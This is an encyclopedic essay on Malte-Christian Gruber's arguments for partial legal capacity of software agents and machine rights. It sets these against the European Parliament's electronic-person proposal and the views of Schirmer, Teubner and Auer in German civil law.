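# Malte-Christian Gruber on electronic personhood and machine rights

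## Legal capacity and the proposal for an electronic person

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status under which an autonomous machine could itself be liable for damage. The idea reached a wide public in February 2017, when the European Parliament listed it as an option for future liability law, though lawyers had written about it since at least 2004. Malte-Christian Gruber, a German legal scholar, has argued since 2012 for a narrower proposal, in which a software agent can hold some legal capacities in its own name without becoming a full person. A software agent is a program that acts for a user without instructions for each step, for example by concluding contracts.

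Gruber is professor of civil law and legal philosophy at the University of Giessen, according to the seminar announcement *Recht und Kritik* (2026). He qualified in Frankfurt, where, according to his publication list, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2025), he wrote a doctoral thesis in 2005 on legal protection for non-human life, covering animal welfare, nature conservation and environmental law, and a habilitation in 2013, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor. He has also held a professorship in Switzerland, where the University of Lucerne lists technology law and the theory of private law among his interests. He therefore came to machines after years of work on animals and habitats, and in his later texts living things keep a stronger claim to legal protection than artefacts do.

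### Capacity by degrees

Legal capacity (*Rechtsfähigkeit*) is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Whoever has it can own a house, owe a debt or inherit. Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, argues that legal capacity in German law is not all or nothing, though section 1 of the German Civil Code (BGB) can make it seem so by dating human legal capacity from the completion of birth. He gives examples any German lawyer would recognise.

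Gruber describes the unborn child, for example, as having partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), meaning capacity limited to certain rights, duties or functions. Under section 1923(2) BGB, a child conceived before a relative's death and born alive afterwards inherits as if it had been born before the death. Section 823(1), the general rule on wrongful injury, also covers damage to a child's health before birth.

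The civil-law partnership gained legal capacity by another route. It is the simplest German form of joint enterprise, an agreement between two or more people to pursue a common purpose. Such partnerships dealt with others under their own names and addresses long before the Civil Code had a term for their status. In 2000 the legislature added section 14(2), which defines a partnership with legal capacity as one that can acquire rights and incur liabilities, and the Federal Court of Justice then recognised the civil-law partnership as a legal subject within limits. The same court later held that a condominium association, the body formed by the owners of flats in one building, has partial legal capacity. This means that the association itself, and not only each owner, can owe money for roof repairs.

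Legislation has since superseded the case law that Gruber cites. Condominium associations acquired general capacity in December 2020, and since January 2024 the Civil Code has expressly distinguished partnerships that have capacity from those that do not, so "partial" is no longer the best word for the capacity of either. But their capacity did develop as Gruber describes, from commercial practice to the courts and then into legislation.

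Gruber takes the theory behind this from Eugen Ehrlich, an Austrian pioneer of the sociology of law, who published a book on legal capacity in 1909. Ehrlich thought that legal capacity, like property or the family, had developed over a thousand years and still bore the marks of every stage, and that any short definition of it would be vague. He was thinking mainly of gradations among humans, in the political, family, property and personal rights that different societies gave to some people and withheld from others. Gruber extends these gradations to partnerships and associations. He concludes that there are many legal capacities, some wider than others, and that new kinds can develop when society or technology changes.

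These examples alone do little to support legal capacity for machines. An unborn child will normally become a full legal person, and a partnership or an owners' association consists of people who already are. Software has no such future and no members. The examples show that German lawyers can work with partial legal capacity, which refutes the objection that an entity must have all of it or none, but they do not settle which entities may have it.

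### Persons and attribution

Gruber draws on Kant, who in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) defined a person as "a subject whose actions can be imputed to him". Imputation, or attribution (*Zurechnung*), means treating an act or its effects as someone's own. Gruber concedes that Kant meant only human beings, who are able to act under moral laws. But he is interested in the form of the definition, which identifies a person by whether actions can be imputed to them, not by a body or simply by membership of the human species.

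Gruber (2016) argues in *Warum Nicht-Menschenrechte?* ("Why non-human rights?") that there is nothing natural about the legal status of human beings as "natural persons". The Prussian legal code of 1794 explicitly tied personhood to rights, calling a human being a person in so far as he enjoys certain rights in civil society. If personhood is a role that the law assigns to mark who acts and who bears rights and duties, lawyers could in principle assign it to something other than a human being, as they have long done with companies.

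This reading goes beyond Kant's definition, which concerns a subject whose actions *can* be imputed. For Kant, freedom makes imputation possible, so a Kantian could accept the definition and still deny that a program qualifies, because the program chooses nothing freely. Gruber moves from "can be imputed" to "is in fact treated as the author" by drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom persons are constructs of social communication. Readers who reject that step will think that attribution depends on something already present in the actor. They still have to explain company law, which attributes actions to companies that have no inner freedom, although human beings make the companies' decisions.

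If Gruber is right that legal capacity "does not depend directly on any intrinsic properties of an entity" and that the law ascribes it for a function, then a machine's lack of such properties does not exclude it, but the same holds for a river, a pension fund or a chess program. An argument for counting a particular machine among legal subjects must therefore also show what purpose the ascription would serve. Gruber's answer, which he takes from the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, is that it helps people deal with uncertainty. They personify a counterpart when they can no longer predict it as they would an object and have to deal with it as an actor that may resist them. Whether any software has reached that point is a question about software and commerce that neither Ehrlich nor Kant can answer. Even if some software has, that would not settle whether the machine deserves protection for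 its own sake, which Gruber treats as a separate question.

### Damage and contracts that lead back to no one

The practical reason for the debate is concern about liability. Gruber's article *Gefährdungshaftung für informationstechnologische Risiken* (2013), on strict liability for the risks of information technology, starts from the early railways. Nineteenth-century law made people pay for harm only if they were at fault. Steam power could injure passengers and workers even when everyone had taken care, so in many accidents there was nobody to sue, and the victims bore the cost of a technology from which the operators profited. Legislators responded with strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*), under which the operator pays for damage from a risky activity without proof of fault. In exchange, operators were not liable for purely financial loss or in exceptional cases such as *force majeure*,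 and fixed maximum sums made the risk insurable.

Since then, Germany has legislated for one technology at a time, with statutes for motor vehicles in 1909, aviation in 1922, nuclear power in 1959 and genetic engineering in 1990. It had no such statute for robots when Gruber wrote, and its courts refuse to extend existing strict liability statutes to new risks by analogy.

If a household robot that adapts to its surroundings knocks a visitor down the stairs, the visitor could sue the manufacturer under the Product Liability Act, which requires a defect but no fault. Gruber doubts that anyone could find the defect, which might lie in the design, the code, the hardware or a network of connected devices. The defect must also have existed when the robot went on sale. It is unclear what would count as a defect in a machine built to cope with situations its makers did not foresee. Even if the visitor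 finds one, the manufacturer can escape liability by showing that no one could have detected it with the science and technology available at the time of sale. A negligence claim fails if the manufacturer proves that it took due care in designing, making, explaining and monitoring the product.

That leaves the owner as the person who could be liable. Judges would probably ask whether the owner had supervised the robot properly. Gruber expects them to invent new duties of supervision with each case, since that seems fairer than leaving the visitor with the loss. But the robot is useful because nobody has to supervise it. No owner could fulfil these duties, so the courts would be imposing strict liability under the name of negligence.

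Contracts raise a parallel difficulty, which Forster and Rieder (2021) examine under the German Civil Code in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*. In high-frequency trading, an algorithm determines the timing, number and volume of orders. A contract under German law rests on declarations of intent, which presuppose some human conduct. One could regard the program as a messenger, but a messenger carries someone else's declaration, and here the program has produced the declaration itself. One could regard it as a representative with authority to bind its user, but a representative who exceeds that authority is personally liable to the other party under section 179, and a program has no assets to pay with. One could also attribute the declaration to the user, but this becomes less convincing the more the program decides.

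The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) gives two accounts of how wide the gap is. One recital states that the traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions, because they would not identify the party responsible for compensation. Another, two recitals earlier, concedes that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. This concession seems to me too important to leave in a recital, because it means that a rule is missing and that there are plenty of people it could apply to. In 2013, Gruber thought that the law already had enough constructions on offer, and he listed them: leave the loss with the victim, require negligence, impose strict liability on the manufacturer, operator or user, or treat the robot as a legal person with assets of its own. An untraceable accident is a reason to choose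 among these, but it does not by itself favour making the robot a legal person.

### Paragraph 59(f)

The resolution began as a draft report of 31 May 2016 by Delvaux (2016), *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Mady Delvaux was the rapporteur of Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 February 2017, but this did not make it law. In the European Union the Commission proposes legislation, and the law firm Dentons explained at the time that the Commission could decline Parliament's request if it gave reasons.

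In paragraph 59 Parliament called on the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law. Six examples follow:

- (a) compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, taken out by producers or owners, as with cars;
- (b) a compensation fund, with purposes beyond paying for damage that no insurance covers;
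- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee and periodic contributions;
- (e) a registration number linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the fund's limits and contributors;
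- (f) a specific legal status for robots "in the long run".

Under option (f), "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could have the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that electronic personality might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal independently with third parties. The option includes a duty to compensate but no rights. Three paragraphs earlier, Parliament had noted that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

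Later writers have often overstated Parliament's proposal. Forster and Rieder, for instance, write that Parliament asked the Commission to give autonomous robots the status of an electronic person. Parliament only asked the Commission to consider this as one of several options.

Parliament's proposal also fits Gruber's own subject poorly. Parliament wanted the Commission to take into account several characteristics of a "smart robot", including "at least a minor physical support". A trading program on a server would probably not meet that description, but Gruber had such programs in mind when he wrote about partial capacity in electronic commerce.

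Critics attacked the idea of an electronic person in an open letter in 2018, and Parliament dropped it in a resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for artificial intelligence. Parliament stated that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, because harm from them nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Where nobody can trace a harmful act to a particular human input, the law can still hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, backed by compulsory insurance, which is close to how legislators once dealt with the railways.

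The Commission has never proposed an electronic person. Its draft AI liability directive of 2022, which it withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to prove claims against existing persons. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product.

### Chronology

Gruber published his main arguments before the resolution, so where they overlap with it, he was not responding to it. His 2013 article presents the "electronic person" as an option, and in 2014 he credited the concept to Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner, who had written about it ten years earlier. He was also not responding to the later proposals for partial legal capacity by Jan-Erik Schirmer (2016) and Gunther Teubner (2018).

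| Date | Text or event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Gruber's German chapter on legal subjects and partial legal subjects in electronic commerce |
| 2013 | Gruber's article on strict liability for information technology |
| 2014 | English version of the 2012 chapter, as a Frankfurt research paper; Gruber's *Was spricht gegen Maschinenrechte?* ("What speaks against machine rights?") |
| 2016 | Delvaux's draft report; Schirmer's article; Gruber's *Warum Nicht-Menschenrechte?* |
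| February 2017 | Parliament's resolution on robotics |
| 2018 | Teubner's article; the critics' open letter |
| 2019 | Gruber's *Mensch oder Maschine* ("Human or machine") |
| October 2020 | Parliament's resolution on AI liability |
| 2023 | Gruber's article on liability models for medical AI systems |
| 2025 | Gruber and Jann Maatz's *Nichtmenschliche Zurechnungssubjekte* ("Non-human subjects of attribution") |

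## Partial legal capacity for software agents: Gruber, Schirmer and Teubner

Gruber's argument about software agents begins with a case in which no software acted on its own. German lawyers know the case, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, as "Halzband", after a seller's misspelling of *Halsband* (necklace). A woman had used her husband's eBay account to offer a necklace in the style of Cartier, with a minimum bid of 30 euros. The husband kept his login details in a desk she could also open. The court ruled that an account holder who has not kept the login details safe is liable for someone else's misuse of the account "as if he had acted himself".

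The court treated the husband as the infringement's author, although a milder doctrine was available. Under interferer liability (*Störerhaftung*), someone who contributes to another person's infringement and neglects a reasonable duty to check has to end the infringement but does not count as its author.

Gruber finds this hard to justify on ordinary grounds. When the husband put his password in the desk, nobody's trade mark was yet in danger, so his carelessness was hardly a breach of a duty to Cartier. The court relied instead on the danger that people trading on eBay could no longer tell who was behind an account. But contract law is chiefly what protects people's interest in knowing who they are dealing with, and the court imposed liability whether or not anyone was in real doubt about the seller. The nearest parallel is the rule that makes business owners liable for infringements by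 their employees, but that rule covers only acts connected with the business.

Gruber therefore reads the judgment as a change in who the legal subject is. On this reading, the husband is liable because something happened in a technical area that belongs to his legal identity, and what he did or intended hardly matters. Gruber calls such a combination of a human and a technical artefact an extended legal subject. He acknowledges that the judges did not use this language. They wrote about duties and safeguards, and may simply have wanted to ensure that the victim of an infringement had someone to sue.

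He would speak of a new subject only where nobody can plausibly separate the human's share of responsibility from the artefact's, and most dealings between people and technology create no such subject. He doubts that the husband's account met this test, since anyone can open an eBay account under a false name. The Federal Court of Justice soon declined to apply the Halzband standard to copyright infringements through a Wi-Fi connection, and in 2011 it declined to hold an account holder to a contract that someone else had concluded through the account without permission. Halzband therefore does not settle who is party to a contract that a program concludes.

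### From extension to representative

One could still treat a software agent as a larger version of the husband's account, so that whatever the program declares counts as its user's declaration. For ordinary information technology, Gruber would accept a tidier version of this rule. Users would be liable in general for a defined part of their systems, and judges would not have to devise a new duty of care in every case. Because users would know the extent of their liability beforehand, they could buy insurance or set money aside.

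Gruber thinks the model fails for software agents. A software agent is an artefact like the eBay account, but it acts itself, whereas the account was inert and a person acted through it. The user often cannot foresee what the agent will do. Gruber describes the tie between user and agent as at best a loose association, which the agent's independent behaviour keeps disrupting. Extending the user's duties to everything the agent did would fail for the same reason as a duty to supervise a household robot.

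This is a good argument against liability based on duties of supervision. It is weaker against his own tidier version, because someone who is liable regardless of fault does not need to control the agent and can insure against the risk. The case for giving the agent its own legal status therefore has to rest mainly on contracts, where it is hard to say whose declaration the program has produced.

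Gruber suggests comparing the agent with a human representative. Under sections 164 and following of the Civil Code, a representative makes their own declaration in the principal's name, within the authority the principal has granted. The contract is then between the principal and the other party. If this applied to software, nobody would have to pretend that the user had personally decided on each purchase. The user would have chosen to act through an agent, and the agent would have made the declaration.

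German lawyers generally reject out of hand the idea that a program can act as a representative. They argue that a representative must be a legal subject, and that a program has no legal capacity, let alone the competence to conclude transactions. Gruber replies that legal capacity comes in degrees. A software agent could have partial capacity, limited at first to making binding declarations for someone else, without thereby gaining the capacity to marry, inherit or sue.

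The objection is correct about current law, because neither the legislature nor the courts have given software even this much capacity. Gruber's reply concerns what they could do. Section 165 of the Civil Code partly supports him, since it lets a twelve-year-old conclude a binding contract on behalf of an adult, who bears the consequences. But the child is already a full legal subject and lacks only full competence to contract, whereas a program would need both legal status and competence.

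Gruber adds a possible second capacity, the ability to own property. An agent could then use its own assets to meet claims arising from risky transactions, and the user would have to provide those assets before putting the agent to work. This addresses the problem Forster and Rieder raised, that a program has nothing to pay with if it exceeds its authority. Gruber also mentions compulsory insurance as an alternative to ownership.

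Gruber credits the comparison with representatives to a 2006 article by Teubner, whom he also thanks for comments on his text. He follows Teubner in expecting the rules for software to develop into a special law of representation, somewhat different from the one for humans. Gruber adds an account of when software is merely part of somebody and when it has become somebody, in law, to a limited extent. His only test for telling the two apart is how loose the association is.

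### Schirmer's "sophisticated servants"

Jan-Erik Schirmer, a German private lawyer, proposed partial legal capacity for autonomous systems in 2016 and later developed it in English. In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer (2019) explains that full legal personality would close the gaps in responsibility but lead into what he calls the "humanization trap". He argues that people in Western legal systems see personality as primarily a moral matter. Once an entity is a person, lawyers presume that it can have every right that persons have, and anyone who wants to withhold one must justify it. Legislators who made a delivery robot a person would have to explain why it had no claim to worker protection or constitutional rights.

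Partial capacity reverses this burden. The entity starts with no rights or duties, and anyone who wants to add one has to show that the entity's function requires it. Schirmer's model is a company in the process of being incorporated. German law treats such a company as a legal subject as far as its formation requires, so it can buy equipment and employ staff, but it does not yet have the capacities that depend on registration.

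He then asks what autonomous systems are for. A car drives to take its passenger somewhere, and a trading algorithm trades on the account of whoever deploys it. Such systems act autonomously but on someone else's behalf, much as a servant does for a master. He proposes that they should count as legal subjects "insofar as this status reflects their function as sophisticated servants". He expects this rule to be useful in forming contracts and even in criminal law. He leaves aside the possibility that machines might one day need protection from their masters, because he does not consider it urgent.

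Schirmer thus sets a clearer limit than Gruber, who lists capacities that an agent might hold but gives no rule for adding more. The trap may be less dangerous than Schirmer suggests. German companies are full legal persons, and nobody has to justify denying them parental leave. Under Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, fundamental rights apply to domestic legal persons only as far as the nature of each right permits, so German lawyers already have a way to withhold rights that do not suit a legal person. Schirmer accepts that morality also demands personality for human associations to some extent. He could answer that companies have people behind them while machines would claim rights for themselves, but that assumes someone would press such claims on the machines' behalf.

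Schirmer's English summary presents his proposal as a response to the European Parliament and mentions neither Gruber nor Teubner. The resemblance between his proposal and Gruber's is inferred from a comparison of the texts.

### Teubner's three risks

Teubner returned to the subject in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), twelve years after the article that Gruber had used. He distinguishes three risks, which arise from the autonomy of a single agent, its close association with a human, and its connection with other computers. He proposes a different legal status for each.

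For the autonomy risk, Teubner needs a criterion for when software acts rather than merely functions. He sets three conditions in a shorter version of *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* published under the same title (Teubner 2019). The agent's program must require it to choose between alternatives, the choice must involve optimising several criteria, and a programmer must be unable to predict the behaviour or explain it afterwards, and so able only to correct it later. He calls this decision under uncertainty. He does not require consciousness, empathy or even the ability to learn unaided, because people would then bear uncompensated losses caused by agents that lacked these capacities.

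An agent that meets these conditions should be able to represent its principal. Critics object that it lacks the awareness of making a legally binding declaration, which lawyers once thought essential to any contract. Teubner points out that the Federal Court of Justice no longer requires this awareness of humans either, only that others may take the behaviour as a binding declaration and that the speaker could have recognised this with due care. He sees no reason why a programmer could not build knowledge of such social norms into software.

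Teubner goes further than Gruber on liability after a contract is concluded. If a hotel clerk wrongly cancels a guest's booking, section 278 BGB makes the hotel liable for the clerk's fault as if it were its own. If a program makes the same mistake, German lawyers mostly ask whether the hotel itself was at fault, and a hotel that chose and maintained its software carefully may owe the guest nothing. Teubner regards this as unequal treatment of identical tasks. He would treat the program as an assistant under section 278, which in his view requires giving it limited legal capacity. A court could also reach the same result by applying section 278 to software by analogy, which would leave little need for a new legal subject.

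Outside contract, he would hold the operator liable whenever the agent makes an unlawful decision, even if every human involved took care. He prefers this to the kind of strict liability imposed on railways, which applies to lawful activities. In his view, the danger with software agents is a wrong decision, not a malfunctioning thing. Strict liability also usually excludes purely financial loss, which is the loss a trading program is most likely to cause.

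The association risk arises when a human and a program work together so closely that nobody can tell whose contribution led to the result. In *Digital Personhood?*, Teubner (2018) would make the association itself the contracting party, and a court would judge its conduct as a whole. Gruber's extended legal subject is similar and also draws on the idea of an association of humans and non-humans. But Gruber enlarges the human, who remains the one liable, while Teubner creates a new entity beside the human. Teubner concedes that nobody has yet tried his approach.

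When many algorithms interact, as when several firms' programs react to one another's prices, there may be no identifiable actor. Teubner proposes that the law create a risk pool for this network risk. Everyone whose decisions or programs fall within a defined area would have to join the pool and share the liability. The area's boundary would depend on whether it is suited to collective management of the risk. The three forms could exist side by side, depending on how people use the algorithms.

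Teubner rejects full personhood throughout, because he thinks legal status should match the role. His later retrospective, *My Numerous Detours* (2024), calls full personhood for algorithms "premature". He argues that lawyers should personify something only when social institutions already treat it as a participant. Algorithms already act for others in an established practice of digital assistance, but there is no comparable practice of algorithms running businesses for themselves. If one emerged, he thinks full personhood might become necessary. His reasoning does not rely on Schirmer's warning about moral expectations.

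### An agent that orders the wrong goods

The following case shows where the three differ, though none of them discusses it. A café owner uses a software agent to restock coffee. She wants twenty kilos, but the agent orders two hundred from a wholesaler.

Suppose she has authorised the agent to buy supplies without limit. On all three views the agent has made a declaration in her name and within its authority, so she has a contract for two hundred kilos. Her wish for twenty concerns only her relationship with the agent. She might try to rescind the contract for mistake, but under section 166 BGB the relevant mistake is the representative's, and it is unclear what would count as a mistake in a program that followed its calculations exactly.

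Now suppose that she has authorised orders of up to fifty kilos, that the wholesaler does not know this, and that she has done nothing to suggest a wider authority. Under section 177 the contract takes effect only if she approves it. If she refuses, the wholesaler can claim performance or damages from a human representative under section 179. If the representative is a program, the three proposals lead to different results.

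| | Agent within its authority: who is party to the contract? | Agent beyond its authority: who pays? | Does the agent own anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber | The café owner | The agent from its own assets, or an insurer | Possibly, as an additional capacity |
| Schirmer | The café owner | No specific rule in his summary | Only if its serving function requires it |
| Teubner | The café owner, or the association if she and the agent work as one | Probably the café owner, who is liable for the agent's breach of duty | Not for the role of representative |

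The entries for the second situation apply each author's general principles to a case he did not decide. Schirmer's principle makes it hard to justify letting the agent own assets, since a servant who spends the master's money needs none of its own, though one could argue that a compensation fund is part of serving safely. Under Teubner's approach, the café owner may escape the contract and still owe damages, which protects the wholesaler but weakens the limit she set. If Teubner treated the owner and the agent as an association, the wholesaler would also have to find out what assets the association had, and in a small café these would be the owner's.

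As long as the agent stays within its authority, partial capacity changes the legal explanation but not the outcome. The café owner would also have to pay if a court attributed the program's order to her. The new status makes a practical difference only when the agent exceeds its authority or breaches a duty, and the outcome then depends on who provides the money.

### Auer's objection

Marietta Auer, a German private law scholar and legal theorist, answered Teubner in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019). She argues that partial capacity is neither necessary nor even suitable for dealing with the risks he describes. She does not discuss Gruber, but several of her arguments also apply to him.

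Auer first denies that the ability to communicate makes something a legal subject. Product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and being liable does not give the manufacturer legal capacity. Lawyers can therefore regulate collective or digital processes without personifying them. If every social system needed a legal subject, so would ecosystems and communities of plants and animals, and Auer remarks that she would sooner give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats.

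Auer also rejects unpredictability as a sign of autonomy, since builders and drivers face decisions under uncertainty too. In private law, autonomy means the ability to shape one's own affairs responsibly, for instance by making contracts, and Auer holds that only humans make autonomous decisions in this sense. She also finds the analogy with representation circular. A representative makes a declaration of his or her own, so one would have to find such a declaration in software before applying the rules on representation by analogy. She thinks Teubner assumes the analogy and then infers the declaration from it.

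Her argument about incentives concerns the purpose of those rules. Representatives may exceed their authority for reasons of their own, and personal liability under section 179 discourages them. A program does not fear losing its assets, and if its designers can make it calculate the cost of exceeding its authority, they can more easily make it stay within that authority. Gruber suggests that agents might own property, and her argument counts against this only to the extent that the property is meant to deter. The property would still serve to compensate the wholesaler even if the program were indifferent to losing it. Teubner makes the operator pay for the agent's wrong decisions, and the operator is a person or company that liability can deter.

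Auer's more fundamental objection concerns accidental loss. Teubner calls it a gap when a customer bears damage that a program caused without anyone's fault. Auer replies that compensation is the exception in private law, and that there is nothing scandalous about most losses staying with the person who suffers them. Anyone who wants to shift a loss to the operator must justify doing so, and the involvement of software is not a sufficient reason by itself. She expects the courts to respond to the new risks with stricter, more objective duties of care and rules on the burden of proof. Gruber had worried about exactly this in the case of household robots.

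The two sides also disagree about social practice. Gruber and Teubner think that people in business already treat some programs as making their own declarations, and that lawyers should follow. Auer doubts that any such social norm exists. Neither side offers a survey of traders or a study of how wholesalers regard automated orders. The sociologist Alfons Bora, who describes himself as only an interested spectator of the legal debate, offers Teubner theoretical support. In *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2019), he suggests looking at how people take turns in conversation. Words such as "I" change their reference with the speaker. If a program takes its turn in this way, it becomes an address in communication, to which others can attribute statements whether or not it has a will. That would explain how a program could come to be treated as making declarations, but not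 who should pay for an automated order such as the two hundred kilos of coffee.

Teubner's shorter article appeared on the same day as Auer's criticism, so it contains no reply to her. His retrospective does bear on one of her points. She had meant the forests and ponds as a reason to doubt his theory, but Teubner accepts this consequence and welcomes legal personality for rivers and mountains, provided that it builds on communities already organised around them. This proviso gives him a way of deciding which social systems call for a legal subject. The retrospective does not answer her charge of circularity.

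### Gruber's later work

Gruber has since returned to the subject with Jann Maatz, one of his doctoral students at Giessen. They published an article on non-human subjects of attribution in 2025 and wrote the entries on the electronic person and on partial legal capacity in a 2026 commentary on artificial intelligence. Maatz has also continued the inquiry into extended human subjects on his own. His article on the legal protection of personality (Maatz 2025) takes up Gruber's question of whether a human being still has only one body.

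Gruber's emphasis changes in a 2024 paper on liability for climate change, published in the same journal issue as Teubner's retrospective. On Teubner's account, Gruber argues there for collective responsibility on both sides of a claim. Endangered ecological entities would receive carefully limited rights, and collective risk pools would be liable when their typical dangers harmed vulnerable species. Gruber also rejects the assumption, which underlies Auer's argument about representatives, that liability works by giving rational individuals finely tuned incentives. He wants legislators to set binding goals and find the instruments by trial and error. Teubner supports this and wants to extend it to digital liability. In 2012 Gruber had asked when a single agent separates from its user. Under the 2024 proposal, a group would be liable without anyone first having to identify the agent that caused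 the harm.

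## Whether machines could have rights of their own

When a software agent orders coffee as its user's representative, its legal capacity serves the user and the wholesaler, whereas machine rights would serve the machine itself. Gruber bases this distinction on Ehrlich's definition of legal capacity, which includes both the ability to enter into legal relations and the opportunity to enjoy a legally protected advantage. He argues that software could have the ability to enter into legal relations, but legal protection is an "additional qualitative step" that he does not take in his case for software agents.

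Gruber holds that whether a program takes part in legal relations depends on how other people treat its declarations. He is less certain that protection depends on other people in the same way. Protection involves dignity and what the political theorist Hannah Arendt called the right to have rights, meaning the right to belong to a community that grants rights. Gruber admits that one would like to reserve dignity for human beings, or at least for living ones, and that making dignity depend on an observer seems odd. He still keeps protection within his general theory, so it also comes in degrees, and non-humans can have some of it.

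In his 2013 article on liability, Gruber imagined a robot that could own assets but could not hold the basic rights that the German constitution guarantees. Its assets would pay for the damage it caused, and its owner could still scrap it without wronging it. This offers an answer to the critics' fear, in their 2018 open letter, that a robot with the status of a person would acquire human rights. Gruber called robots with "machine rights" a widespread fantasy of the future, partly because engineers were not trying to build artificial individuals. Surgical robots depended on surgeons, and self-driving cars would depend on traffic guidance systems.

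Even a useful capacity may need some protection. If the state seized the assets of a robot without basic rights, the robot could not object, whereas a German company can invoke the constitutional guarantee of property. The robot's user or creditors would have to object in their own names. This difficulty does not undermine Gruber's distinction, because they would be defending the money for their own sake.

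### Conditions for protecting a machine

Gruber set out conditions for protecting a machine in the closing pages of his text on electronic commerce. There he argues that intelligence is not enough. A program could behave as intelligently as a human being and still have no claim to basic rights. People would first have to accept it as a member of human society, and he thinks they could do so only under certain conditions:

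- The machine is socially close to human beings, who can perceive it as similar to themselves.
- It has a mental and a physical identity.
- It strives for recognition, or at least for attention, as living creatures do.
- It has some social competence and some capacity for mutual understanding.

Even a machine that met all of these conditions would have only a prospect of sympathy, care and legal protection of its dignity. Gruber connects them with the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between dealing with someone as a person and managing them as an object. For example, people resent a colleague who insults them but just repair a printer that jams. A machine with rights would have to be one that people could resent, thank or forgive.

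Gruber calls acceptance into society a "moral and legal birth". He points out that even the "completion of birth" in the Civil Code rests on a decision about who counts as human and when membership of society begins, not on medical fact alone. A machine would become a member gradually and gain legal personality at the end of the process.

Human beings do not have to go through this process. A newborn has full legal capacity even though it understands nobody and has no social competence, and an adult in a coma does not lose that capacity. Gruber's conditions must therefore be requirements for artefacts only, not for protection in general, and he needs a reason for exempting the newborn but not the machine.

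### Thinking and the living body

Gruber requires a physical identity because he thinks that a mind needs a living body. He rejects an older view, which he associates with the philosopher Hilary Putnam among others, that the mind resembles a program and could run on almost any hardware. In his view, a being thinks only if its thoughts have acquired their meaning through what its body has done and undergone over its own life, not if someone else has merely programmed them into it.

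He then draws on neuroscientists' finding that the motor system, which controls movement, also helps people locate objects and recognise what others are doing. On this account, someone who watches a person reach for a cup understands the movement partly by simulating it. Two beings can share a world of action only if each can follow the other's movements as though they were its own. Gruber concludes that this requires a human body, or at least a living one.

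The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The research concerns how humans and other animals understand actions, and it does not exclude other ways of doing so. Neuroscientists have disputed how much the motor system contributes to understanding even in humans. If understanding does require movement and perception, a robot with arms and cameras has both. Nothing in the argument requires cells or a metabolism, so it shows at most that a thinking being needs a body, not that the body must be alive.

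The premise about programming has become weaker since 2012. Developers now train AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their answers. Gruber could reply that the data record other people's lives and that the system has no bodily experience of its own. That argument would exclude a language model, but perhaps not a robot that had learned for years from its own movements and accidents. Humans also learn most of their concepts from other people.

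Gruber writes that in the distant future people might come to regard a humanoid robot as a living being, and even as human-like, despite its artificial origin. For this to happen, they would have to be able to empathise with its actions and perceive it as having experiences, feelings and vulnerabilities like their own. He says this would mark the beginning of "a new form of legal subjectivity".

Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a living body can think, because believing that a robot is alive does not make it so. The two passages fit together better if the embodiment argument is about recognition: people feel close to beings with bodies like theirs, and lawyers eventually do too. This reading suits Gruber's view that legal status depends on attribution, but it also makes protection depend on appearances. A robot built to wince and plead while feeling nothing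 would have a better chance of protection than a suffering machine in a metal box.

Some users feel close to present-day chatbots, which suggests that a body matters less to sympathy than Gruber expected. But a chatbot has no physical identity, and he would not grant it rights just because its users were fond of it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) starts from the growing autonomy and unpredictability of AI systems, which for Gruber could justify a limited capacity but not protection. Opponents of rights or legal personhood for AI systems argue that either could obscure human responsibility. Gruber's conditions also exclude today's systems from rights, but because they lack a body and a place in human society.

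### Rights from one-sided care

Gruber's 2016 essay begins with refugees in the Balkans and on the Mediterranean. Gruber argues that human rights in practice protect citizens and, at best, refugees who have already arrived. Those still on the way belong to no community that would grant them rights. They lack what Arendt called the right to have rights, and even this depends on other people ascribing it. Being human is therefore not enough to secure rights. Gruber concludes that, since "natural person" is itself a status the law assigns, nobody can refuse rights to non-humans simply because they lack that status.

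Gruber then turns to animals and habitats, which cannot fight for recognition. Lawyers have usually understood rights as part of a reciprocal relationship between autonomous people. Gruber proposes that rights can also arise from one-sided care, based on the vulnerability of living beings. An animal could have a right even if it will never return the care a person gives it. He wants human dignity to become the "dignity of the living".

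Machines have a smaller place in the essay. Gruber's scale of capacities extends, in principle, to full legal personhood. But he adds that only living beings will be considered for full status in the foreseeable future, and he gives no separate reason for this.

The essay is hard to reconcile with the conditions Gruber set earlier for machines. A pond does not strive for recognition and cannot understand anyone, so it would fail most of them, yet he would consider giving it rights. The two texts are consistent only if living things gain protection through their vulnerability and artefacts gain it through membership of human society. This would also explain why the newborn is exempt. But this reading relies heavily on the difference between living and non-living things, and the embodiment argument does not establish that this difference matters.

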